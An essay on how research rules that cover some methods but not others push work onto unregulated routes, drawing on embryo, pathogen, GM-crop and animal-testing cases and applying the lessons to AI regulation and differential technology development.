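# How uneven research rules shift frontier work onto less regulated methods, and what follows for AI rules

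## What research rules cover and how work can move outside them

Research rules are laws, funding conditions and professional guidelines that limit how scientists and engineers may do research. Most cover some ways of reaching a result but not others. In the US, an ethics board reviews a study that interviews patients, but a study of the same illness that uses only de-identified records may need no review. Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, but treat embryo models separately. These models are structures grown from stem cells, without fertilisation, that imitate part or all of an early embryo. US limits on dangerous pathogen research are tied to federal funding, and some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

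The worry about such gaps is displacement, which occurs when restricted work, or the effort behind it, reappears where the rule does not apply. Researchers often have more than one technical route to a result. A route the rule does not cover is a substitute if it does some or all of the job of a restricted one. Whether displacement defeats a rule depends on how much work moves and how harmful it is after it moves. People who argue about research rules often forget the second point once they have settled the first.

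### Four families of rule

Human-subjects review requires a committee to approve research on people before it starts. The main US version is the Common Rule, whose text AmeriCorps adopts in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024). The rule applies when a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the research and the investigator either deals with a living person or uses private information or specimens that identify one.

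Limits on embryo research depend on what is being grown and how old it is. Under the UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may keep a human embryo without a licence, and no licence can authorise keeping one after the appearance of the primitive streak, the band of cells that first marks the body's long axis. As originally passed, the Act presumed that the streak had appeared by the end of 14 days, counting from the day the egg and sperm were mixed.

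Limits on pathogen research deal with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed cases make pathogens more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment. The bar applies only if serious harm to society could follow.

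Export controls require companies to get a government licence before shipping listed goods to certain destinations. Since 2022, the US has issued several rounds of controls on advanced chips useful for AI, focusing particularly on China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A chip's performance and destination determine whether the controls apply.

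These triggers differ in type. Human-subjects review and embryo limits are largely method-based rules, triggered by the technique used. An input-based rule is triggered by the use of a resource, such as chips or computing power. The pathogen policy is an outcome-based rule, triggered by what the work produces or could produce, though only within the bounds of federal funding. A developer-based rule is triggered by who does the work. It might cover any company with a research budget above a certain size, whatever its methods.

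### Why coverage is uneven

The scope of research rules partly reflects their history. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) traces its human-subjects rules to public outcry over a series of abuses: the experiments exposed at the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial of 1946, the unethical American studies that the physician Henry Beecher described in 1966, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left poor Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In all of these, researchers wronged people they studied directly, and legislators wrote rules to address such cases. A study that harms people its researchers never meet, through patterns found in pooled data, does not resemble the cases Congress had in mind.

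Funding also explains much of what research rules cover. After Tuskegee, an official panel asked Congress for a permanent body to "regulate at least all federally supported research involving human subjects" (quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust*, 2001). The Common Rule did not go beyond that minimum, and it still reaches only as far as the participating agencies do. (The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules, which HHS explains apply based on the product under study, such as a drug or a medical device.) The pathogen policy is also tied to federal funding. According to a footnote in it, stopping such research at every US entity would take a further act of Congress. For now, the U.S. Government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failure to do so may count against them if they apply for federal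 money.

Legal definitions leave gaps that may be unintended. An earlier version of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Read literally, that excludes a cloned embryo, because cloning involves no fertilisation. The amended Act drops those words. As Parliament first wrote it, the 14-day clock started when egg and sperm were mixed, a step that is absent when making a cloned embryo or an embryo model. Pathogen rules had a similar problem because they relied on lists. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the earlier federal frameworks centred on a limited set of named pathogens, and the 2026 policy replaced them with a test based on consequences.

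Regulators cannot directly measure the moral standing of an embryo or the military value of a computer, so they write rules about related things they can measure, such as an embryo's age in days or a chip's specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, using numerical thresholds to determine which chips qualified. One threshold was a score for total processing performance, as Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Measurable thresholds make a rule easier to enforce, but they also show everyone exactly where it stops applying.

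### Four ways for work to move

Researchers can move outside a rule by changing method, and embryo models are the standard example. BioNews' *Event Review* notes that most countries prohibit culturing embryos past 14 days, and that scientists developed the models partly to understand the stage around implantation.

Researchers can move work outside a rule by doing it somewhere the rule doesn't apply. Shoppers seem to have responded in a similar way when Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks. Purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas, which *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) interprets as a likely sign that people were crossing the boundary to buy. Moving a laboratory is harder than shopping elsewhere, but researchers can get the same result by collaborating with colleagues abroad.

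Researchers can move work outside restrictions on funding by changing funders. James Thomson, the biologist who first isolated human embryonic stem cells, used money from the biotechnology company Geron while Congress barred federal funds for research that destroyed embryos (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*).

They can also shift effort to another stage of the work. A rule that applies when a company releases an AI model leaves the company free to use the same model internally. Similarly, the pathogen policy covers federally funded proposals to build an agent designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit the computer design itself unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part.

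A scientist who joins a company overseas changes both location and funder. Some ways around the rules are also less available than the written rules suggest. HHS notes that many US institutions apply the Common Rule to all their research on people, whatever its funding, so a professor at one of them can't avoid it by replacing a federal grant with a private one.

Criminologists have studied the same problem for longer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. It reserves "displacement" for offenders who continue in some altered way, and calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement". That distinction matters less for research rules. If one laboratory abandons a dangerous line of work and a different laboratory abroad takes it up because of the rule, the danger returns.

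### Growth that would have happened anyway, and work that stops

The use of a substitute can grow after a rule takes effect without the rule being the cause. The 14-day limit, for example, gives scientists a reason to build embryo models, but embryos for research are scarce at any age, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) values the models for what they can reveal about human development and reproduction. Some of that work would have gone ahead without a limit anywhere, so only the work added because of the limit counts as displacement.

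When a rule stops an activity, the activity does not always reappear elsewhere. Crime is one example. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement, and crime had been displaced in 26 percent of them. In 27 percent there was a "diffusion of benefits", with crime also falling in places or categories that the project had not targeted. Where crime did move to another area, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted area. Crime often does not move because a casual shoplifter will not cross town to steal the odd item, and many offenders lack the skills for a new kind of offence.

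How far this carries over to laboratories is uncertain. Researchers usually have more training than shoplifters and care a great deal about their question. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a funding restriction most readily when the field is "hot", when other money is available and when they largely reject the reason for the restriction. A scientist who used the restricted technique only because it was convenient may drop the work and take up another problem.

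### Counting the harm

Suppose a rule stops S units of work, where a unit might be one project. The displacement rate, d, is the amount of substitute work the rule causes, as a share of the work it stops. The relative risk, q, is the harm expected from one unit of the substitute divided by the harm expected from one unit of the restricted work. Count harm in units of the restricted work, so that each stopped project removes 1. The rule removes S, the substitutes put back S × d × q, and so

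change in harm = S × (dq − 1).

A rule backfires only when dq exceeds 1. If a rule stops 40 projects and 30 reappear elsewhere as a result, d is 30/40, or 0.75, and the rule backfires only if q exceeds 4/3.

| Relative risk (q) | Harm removed | Harm put back | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 6 | −34 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | +20 |

If three-quarters of the stopped work reappears, the rule still reduces harm unless the substitute is more than a third riskier than the original. Even complete displacement (d = 1) reduces harm if the substitute is safer. Criminologists similarly call displacement "benign" when it leads to less serious crime, such as petty theft instead of robbery, and "malign" when it leaves matters worse. With diffusion of benefits, d is negative because the rule has discouraged uncovered work too.

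Because q is an average, it can hide a few very dangerous projects. Suppose 27 of the 30 displaced projects carry a tenth of their original risk and the other three carry ten times their original risk. The substitutes then put back 2.7 + 30 = 32.7 units, and harm falls by 7.3. If just one more project were in the dangerous group instead of the safe one, the substitutes would put back 42.6 units, and harm would rise by 2.6. In fields where a few projects hold most of the danger, knowing which projects moved is more important than knowing how many.

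All these numbers are invented for illustration. The formula also leaves out benefits. Some of the 40 stopped projects might have led to a vaccine, and the substitutes might yield more knowledge than the originals or much less. Researchers have rarely measured d or q for any actual rule, so people arguing about whether a restriction backfired are usually guessing at both values.

### How a study can estimate displacement

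Analysts usually estimate a rule's effect with difference-in-differences. They measure how much the restricted field changed after the rule and subtract how much a comparison field changed over the same years. The comparison field's change serves as an estimate of how the restricted field would have changed without the rule. This works only if the two fields would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which nobody can check directly because the restricted field can't be observed without the rule in those years.

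Furman and colleagues applied the method to the limits that the US placed in 2001 on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. They estimated that American output afterwards was 35 to 40 percent below its expected level, with most of the gap in the first years. Their main comparison field was RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes that emerged at about the same time. A comparison field had to be unaffected by the rule, resemble the restricted field beforehand, and plausibly show how the restricted field would have developed without the rule. They took core papers published before the policy and tracked how often later papers from the US and abroad cited them, adjusting for each paper's age and usual citation rate. The policy also had to come as a surprise, because scientists who see a rule coming change their plans early, which makes it harder to compare research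 before and after the rule.

This design is better at detecting a decline than at finding where the work went. Furman and colleagues warn that counting publications works better than tracing citations if a policy is likely to push researchers from one line of work into another. To estimate d, an analyst needs at least three fields: the restricted one, the suspected substitute, and a third that neither the rule nor the displaced researchers affect. In a hypothetical case, the restricted field falls from 100 papers a year to 80, the substitute grows from 50 to 75, and the distant field grows from 200 to 240. At the distant field's growth rate of 20 percent, the restricted field would have reached 120 papers and the substitute 60. The restricted field therefore lost 40 papers and the substitute gained 15, which makes d 15/40, or 0.375. Raw counts alone would show 20 papers lost and 25 gained,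 wrongly suggesting that the rule had produced more work than it stopped.

The restricted field should be compared with the third field, not with its nearest neighbour, because displaced researchers are most likely to move to the neighbour. In the same example, that substitute field grew by 50 percent. Using it as the comparison implies that the restricted field should have reached 150 papers, which raises the apparent loss from 40 to 70. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) identifies the same bias in studies of places, where a policy also affects untreated areas close to treated ones. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, show that the calculation then yields the effect on the restricted group minus the effect on the comparison group, and that the two cannot be separated without further assumptions.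 An estimate of zero could mean that the rule did nothing, or that it changed both groups equally.

Even a good third field cannot reveal work that leaves no trace. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions that offenders may move to places that supply no data, or to offences that victims seldom report, so studies undercount displacement. Research can likewise move to company laboratories that publish little or to secret government programmes, and where such moves are likely, an estimate of d based on published papers will tend to be too low. Estimating q requires a judgement about how harmful each kind of work is, which publication counts cannot provide. People who disagree about the harm of the original research will usually disagree about the substitute as well.

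## The case that uneven rules push work onto unregulated routes

Researchers have rarely measured how much work a rule displaces, but some legal scholars expect a rule to displace a great deal when it covers one method and not the others. In *Perverse Innovation*, the law professor Dan Burk (2015) describes inventions designed to comply with a regulation's wording but "dodge the intended outcome".

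The argument starts from what researchers want, which is usually a result. A plant breeder who wants a lawn grass that survives weedkiller may not care whether a bacterium carries the gene into the plant, a "gene gun" fires it in on metal particles, or radiation happens to produce a suitable mutation. If a rule adds years of review to one of these methods, the breeder will look at the others and take the cheapest one that works. (Someone who wants to study the restricted thing itself, such as a human embryo, has less choice.)

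The substitute is probably worse at first, or the breeder would have chosen it without the rule. But it improves as more breeders adopt it, buy equipment, train students and publish solutions to its problems. Eventually it may attract people who would never have used the restricted method, so the displacement rate, d, can grow and even pass 1. Suppose a rule stops 40 projects and 30 move to the substitute, which later improves enough to attract 20 newcomers. Then d is 50/40, or 1.25, and the rule backfires if q is above 0.8, which can be true even when the substitute is slightly safer than the original.

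By then the regulator has staff and expertise for a method that fewer people use. It may also know less than before about what people are making, because it learned this mainly from applications, and users of the substitute don't have to apply.

### Induced innovation

Economists would call the improvement of the substitute induced innovation, meaning invention that aims to save whatever has become scarce, costly or forbidden. John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when wages rise relative to the cost of machinery, inventors look for ways to use less labour. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to cut total costs and don't care which input the saving comes from. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) avoids this objection by focusing on what inventors can earn. An improvement to a method is worth more when people spend more on that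 method, so inventors tend to work on methods that attract more spending.

Where the spending goes depends on how easily users can switch. The elasticity of substitution, ε, is the percentage rise in the use of route B relative to route A when A becomes one percent more expensive relative to B. In a simplified version of the model, where ε is constant, a rule that multiplies the cost of A by τ multiplies the relative use of B by τ^ε. Each unit of A also costs τ times as much, so spending on B relative to A changes by a factor of

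τ^ε / τ = τ^(ε − 1).

Suppose the rule doubles the cost of A. If ε is 3, relative spending on B rises fourfold and improving B becomes much more profitable. If ε is 1, relative spending does not change. If ε is 0.5, relative spending on B falls by about 30 percent, because users can't easily replace A and so pay the higher price. Inventors then have more reason to find ways of using less A. Both responses are induced innovation, but only improving B moves work outside the rule.

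Uneven rules therefore have a strong effect only if, first, the unregulated method is a close substitute for the regulated one. Acemoglu and three colleagues modeled research on clean and dirty technologies in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, a temporary policy can redirect research permanently, because the clean technology improves while the policy lasts and researchers then have no reason to return to the dirty one. A temporary restriction on a research method could likewise shift work permanently to a substitute.

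The second condition is that researchers can move to the less regulated work. A cell biologist can learn a neighbouring technique in months, but moving between fields requires much more retraining. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno's contrast between restricted biology and freer AI research involves this larger kind of move. The rewards must also be large, since someone has to fund the substitute's development before it works well.

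### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops are the clearest example of a method-based rule that gave developers a reason to switch methods. The EU's main law on them, Directive 2001/18/EC, requires a risk assessment and authorisation before a company can sell a genetically modified organism (GMO), followed by labelling and monitoring. It exempts some older forms of mutagenesis, which alters a plant's own DNA without inserting any from elsewhere. In these older forms, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then keep the useful plants.

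According to Burk, European seed producers responded by moving from gene transfer to mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause mutations. The EU had approved only one application to plant a GMO crop in the two decades before Burk wrote, while mutant crops with traits such as herbicide tolerance faced "essentially no regulation". Burk suspects the switch increased the risk. Mutagenesis makes many unpredictable changes to a plant, while gene transfer makes a few chosen ones, and some mutant crops had to be taken off the market because they contained too much of a natural toxin.

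That would put q above 1, but the harm may still be very small. Conko, Kershen and colleagues (2016), in *A risk-based approach to the regulation of genetically engineered organisms*, also think that regulators should look at a crop's actual risk, yet they consider plant breeding one of the safest technologies in history, even with fairly crude methods. If they are right, the European rule mostly wasted effort and kept useful crops off the market. Burk also gives no figures for how many breeders switched. Breeders already used random mutagenesis before the directive, so some of the crops produced this way would have appeared anyway.

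Gene editing made the line harder to defend, because breeders could change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without adding a foreign gene. In 2015 the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations challenged France's exemption for mutagenesis, citing the dangers of herbicide-resistant varieties. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on 25 July 2018 that only methods with a long safety record kept the exemption (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). The judges reasoned that newer methods could achieve the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and produce new varieties much faster. A breeder could therefore avoid the GMO rules by using radiation to obtain a mutation, but not by using gene editing to make the identical change.

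The ruling did not settle which methods counted as older ones. In 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, decided that the directive covered random mutagenesis performed on cells in a dish instead of on whole plants. The French government did not carry out the decision, partly because the European Commission objected, and the associations went back to court. On 7 February 2023 the EU judges ruled that this technique was exempt. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a variation on an old method loses its exemption if it is likely to produce mutations of a different kind or at a different rate, and growing cells in a dish does not make that likely. In effect, the exemption now depends partly on the mutations a method is likely to produce.

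The EU has since rewritten the law for gene-edited plants. According to the European Commission, the new law has been in force since 16 July 2026, but breeders must follow the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and EU law will treat them much like ordinary plants. Category 2 plants stay under the GMO rules.

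To qualify for category 1 through targeted edits, a plant must meet limits on the changes to its DNA:

- Each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Deletions can be any length.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes.
- The plant may have at most 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, with six sets, could have 120.

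Separate criteria cover plants that receive DNA from species they could be crossed with. Plants with genes from any other species stay under the 2001 directive.

The reform is only partly a move to judging the plant instead of the technique, although the trade press welcomed it as one, as the title of AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) shows. A gene-edited plant cannot qualify for category 1 if it tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide. A herbicide-tolerant crop made with radiation remains exempt from the EU's GMO rules unless a member state decides otherwise, even though the regulation's preamble acknowledges that growing herbicide-tolerant crops badly can create resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique. Breeders will therefore still have a reason to choose the older method for herbicide tolerance, the trait at issue in the French case.

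The reform also removes information that some people want. The campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe complains, according to AgNavigator, that category 1 plants will be undetectable and unlabelled. The regulation requires a public database and labels on seed, but the food will not carry a GMO label. Such a label would be hard to enforce, because laboratories cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence.

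### The American plant-pest trigger

The US arrived at a method-based rule differently. In 1986 the government decided that existing laws were enough to oversee genetically engineered crops. The Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) therefore used its powers over plant pests, as the biochemist and lawyer John Perona explains in *Beyond the Plant Pest Trigger*. The crops were not pests, but most developers made them with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours by inserting DNA into plants. Developers replace the tumour genes with the gene they want, so the bacterium can no longer cause the disease. APHIS still reviewed the resulting crops because some of their DNA came from a pest. A developer who used a gene gun and no pest DNA could avoid that review.

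Developers could ask APHIS whether its rules covered their crop. Camacho, Van Deynze and Chi-Ham (2014), in *Genetically engineered crops that fly under the US regulatory radar*, reviewed the 26 inquiries on record. Nine concerned crops made with a gene gun, and APHIS decided that its rules covered none of them. One was Kentucky bluegrass that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, a trait APHIS had repeatedly reviewed in crops made with the bacterium *Agrobacterium*. In two further cases, researchers had improved a fruit using only genes from plants it could breed with. APHIS regulated the apple, which was made with *Agrobacterium*, but not the grape, which was made with a gene gun.

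Perona counts 22 of the 26 products as outside the rules and reports 30 more such decisions between 2013 and March 2016. Camacho and colleagues found that 2012 was the first year in which these exemptions outnumbered successful petitions to release a regulated crop from oversight. Many inquiries came from small companies and public institutions, for which avoiding expensive review "may be a deliberate strategy".

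This is better evidence than Burk offers for Europe, because it identifies the crops, the methods and the dates. It is still not enough to determine d. A developer who writes to APHIS knows about the exemption, but might have preferred the gene gun anyway or might never sell the crop. The nine gene-gun inquiries came from three organisations, and five were from one company, Ceres, which was developing switchgrass for biofuel. The rules alone also don't explain the timing. APHIS introduced them in 1987, yet 20 of the 26 inquiries date from 2010 to 2012, so something besides the rules must have changed, perhaps the cost of the techniques or awareness that APHIS would exempt them. Developers had also taken more than 100 crops through the regulated route by the time Perona wrote.

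Some people who agree that the trigger caused avoidance want opposite reforms. Camacho and colleagues would exempt many gene-edited plants and judge the rest by their properties, while Perona would set a minimum level of oversight for every crop containing foreign genes. APHIS replaced the trigger with a new rule in 2020, but a federal court struck that rule down in December 2024.

### The same argument about AI

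AI-policy writers have used the crop case to argue for technology-neutral rules, which govern how people use a technology and what results, regardless of how it works. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that one general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help screen job applicants. These uses carry different risks and share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing used to train it, so a rule based on those features will catch the wrong systems. A computing threshold could miss a cheap misinformation bot and catch a harmless climate model. It also encourages companies to design systems that fall just outside it, a point for which Wang and colleagues cite Burk and the European seed producers.

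The European case fits the argument less well than its proponents suggest. The directive covers genetically altered organisms in general and exempts a set of old methods, so the 2018 judgment brought new techniques under the rule. A computing threshold, by contrast, leaves out any new technique that needs less computing until lawmakers change the rule. The American plant-pest trigger is a closer parallel because it also depended on an ingredient that developers learned to do without.

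Wang and colleagues would base most rules on the function and consequences of AI systems. They accept technical triggers only as a last resort, when a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They think catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, may call for such triggers because a penalty afterwards would come too late. Consequences are also harder to check in advance than computing power, which is a common objection to technology-neutral rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that law should not chase new technology at all, because forecasts of its direction are so unreliable.

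Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies the incentive argument to AI companies. When obligations increase with a system's assessed risk, Paz expects companies to reduce their formal exposure without reducing the harm, move functions to other organisations or countries, pass risk to customers, and replace regulated practices with similar ones that attract less attention. For instance, a company might split a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the threshold. Harm then reappears elsewhere, "sometimes with greater intensity and less accountability".

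Paz calls these responses rational, and they probably are, but the paper does not document a company making any of them. Paz also describes AI and its regulation as a complex system, in which an intervention's effects can be much larger or smaller than its size suggests. If so, a rule might also reduce harm more than expected, and it is hard to see why the paper is confident in predicting displacement.

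A plausible incentive to avoid a rule suggests which way work will move, but not how much of it will. *Regulation and Innovation* warns against sweeping generalisations about how regulation affects invention and attributes much of the variation in its effects to how rules are designed. Two rules could create the same incentive to avoid them but displace very different amounts of work, so the incentive alone cannot show that either rule has backfired.

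## The case that restrictions still restrain, and the case for steering on purpose

Some people who doubt that uneven rules are self-defeating think a partial rule stops far more work than it moves. Others accept that work moves and want governments to choose where it goes.

### Why a partial rule can still deter

Not every laboratory will switch to a substitute that is slower, more expensive or less informative. A laboratory has staff who know one technique and equipment that suits it, and some of its projects are not worth doing any other way, so they end when that technique is restricted.

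In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrain technologies ranging from margarine to blinding laser weapons. Bans tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single body made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail when development was cheap and easy to hide, the rewards were high, or many regulators and developers were involved. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s largely because code crosses borders easily.

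Sandberg also thinks bans affect research more than they affect the use of a technology. Drug smugglers are already breaking the law, but most scientists work openly for organisations that try to obey it, and they need grants and the respect of colleagues. Companies often avoid a field if they fear lawsuits or can't tell what regulators will do, so a rule can discourage work it doesn't formally cover.

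After decades of drug prohibition, illegal drugs remain widely available, but scientific research on their use fell drastically. This is good evidence that bans deter researchers. It does little to show that deterring them is beneficial, because some of the lost research might have helped patients, and illegal producers kept inventing drugs that the law did not yet list.

Whether a restriction worked also depends on the standard used to judge it. Sandberg counts the US limits on embryonic stem cell funding among the less successful attempts to restrict research, because private and state money kept the field going. Someone who wanted the research to end would agree, but Furman and colleagues estimated a drop in American output that is large for a rule covering only federal money.

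Delay also reduces displacement. Suppose a rule stops 40 projects a year and researchers need four years to develop a substitute, after which 30 projects a year use it. Over ten years the rule stops 400 projects and moves 180, so d is 0.45 for the decade instead of 0.75. The rule then backfires only if a displaced project is more than 2.2 times as harmful as an original one. Regulators can also use the four years to write a better rule.

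Critics of uneven rules often compare them with a comprehensive rule that no legislature has passed. Suppose a partial rule would certainly reduce harm by 10 units, while a rule covering every method would reduce it by 40 but has a one-in-five chance of passing. Holding out for the broad rule would reduce harm by 8 units on average, less than the partial rule would. The comparison could change if passing the partial rule made legislators think they had dealt with the problem.

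It is hard to say how often restraint has worked. The AI-governance researcher Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people have often held back from strategically promising technologies that many considered inevitable at the time.

However, some technologies go unbuilt because they don't work, so a treaty banning them has little to deter. Sandberg counts the 1977 treaty against military weather modification as a success, but describes the cloud seeding tried in the Vietnam War as limited and unreliable.

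People have not pursued some technologies, or have pursued them more slowly, even when the potential value was high. AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* gives the examples of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. Its author warns that some of the lessons from these cases are very speculative.

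### A test case: gene-edited babies

Human reproductive cloning is a weak test of whether bans deter people. Most countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the bans held simply because hardly anyone wanted to clone a person. Editing embryos' genes is a better test, because some people have a strong reason to want it. Gene-editing treatments are already saving patients with genetic diseases, but those patients can still pass the mutation to their children, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* explains.

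In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. In the United States, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but privately funded laboratories could still edit embryos that they did not implant.

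No further edited babies are publicly known apart from a third child from He's own experiment, but laboratory work on embryos has continued. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that scientists had edited human zygotes (single-cell embryos). Three months later, Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, described Origin Genomics, a New York company that was testing its technology on cells. It hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

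That is a delay of nearly eight years, despite patchy rules and real demand. Stigma and the threat of prison probably explain part of it, but so does the technology. Early editing methods could make unintended changes to DNA, and a careful clinic would have waited for something better whatever the law said. The next few years should help show which mattered more. Clinics will move ahead as editing improves if safety was the main obstacle, but if it was stigma, companies will struggle to find doctors and investors even with a safer method.

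### Differential technology development

Supporters of steering care more about which technologies arrive first than about how much work a rule stops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "differential technological development". He had earlier proposed the "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If that is roughly right, a ban can only postpone a dangerous technology, but people can still influence what protections exist when it arrives. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, which could have spared the Americas massive epidemics.

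Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. The risk-reducing technologies come in three types:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal power station.
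- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the basic technology. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

This reverses the usual attitude to displacement. Someone relying on deterrence wants d to be low, whereas someone trying to steer wants d to be high and q to be low, so that researchers keep producing the benefits by a safer method.

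Sandberg puts more weight on speeding up safe technologies than on slowing dangerous ones, partly because of what Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 laboratories could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

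1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

For a beneficial project the same arithmetic helps, because 19 funders can turn it down and the twentieth can still pay for it.

Early support can also make a substitute cheaper for later users. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11 percent of its starting level (0.8^10). Solar power was uncompetitive at first and needed persistent support before its price fell.

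Steering requires someone to judge in advance which technology is safer, and people often judge badly. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible is an example, and universal vaccines are one proposed defence. Prediction is much harder for general-purpose technologies, which have many uses and indirect effects.

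A rule can also steer research by accident. The bioethicists John Loike and Ruth Fischbach have claimed that the US limits on embryonic stem cell research had a benefit. One possible benefit is faster progress on induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. This counts as a benefit of the limits only if the shortage of federal money for embryonic work sped up that progress, and the gain would still have to outweigh the research that was lost.

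### Steering away from animal tests

Animal research has long been steered deliberately. In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three aims, now called the 3Rs. Replacement means using a method that needs no living animals, reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals, and refinement means causing less suffering to the animals still used.

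For animals, a test on cultured cells has a q close to zero. But a test that misses a poison would shift harm to the people later exposed to it. Regulators therefore ask for validation, which is evidence that a new method gives consistent results and predicts the effect in question.

The EU's ban on animal testing for cosmetics set deadlines before all the replacement tests existed, and the deadlines applied whether or not a replacement was available. *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU* (Knight, Rovida and colleagues, 2021) describes the ban's phases. From 2004, companies could not sell finished cosmetics that they had tested on animals. For ingredients, the ban covered tests for local effects, such as eye irritation, from 2009 and tests for effects on the whole body, such as harm to development, from 2013.

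The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which issues international testing guidelines, approved non-animal replacements for tests of skin irritation, eye irritation and skin sensitisation (the tendency to cause an allergy). In 2016 the EU amended REACH, its general law on chemical safety, to require non-animal methods for these effects unless they were technically infeasible. This timing fits the idea that a ban speeds up invention but doesn't prove it, because European governments had been funding alternatives since before the ban.

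Harm to reproduction has been harder to test without animals than damage to skin. A laboratory can grow a layer of skin and see whether a chemical damages it, but harm to a fetus can involve many organs and stages of growth, which are difficult to reproduce in a dish. Sandberg argues that technical fixes work best when they improve an existing technical core and people can assess them by uncontroversial criteria.

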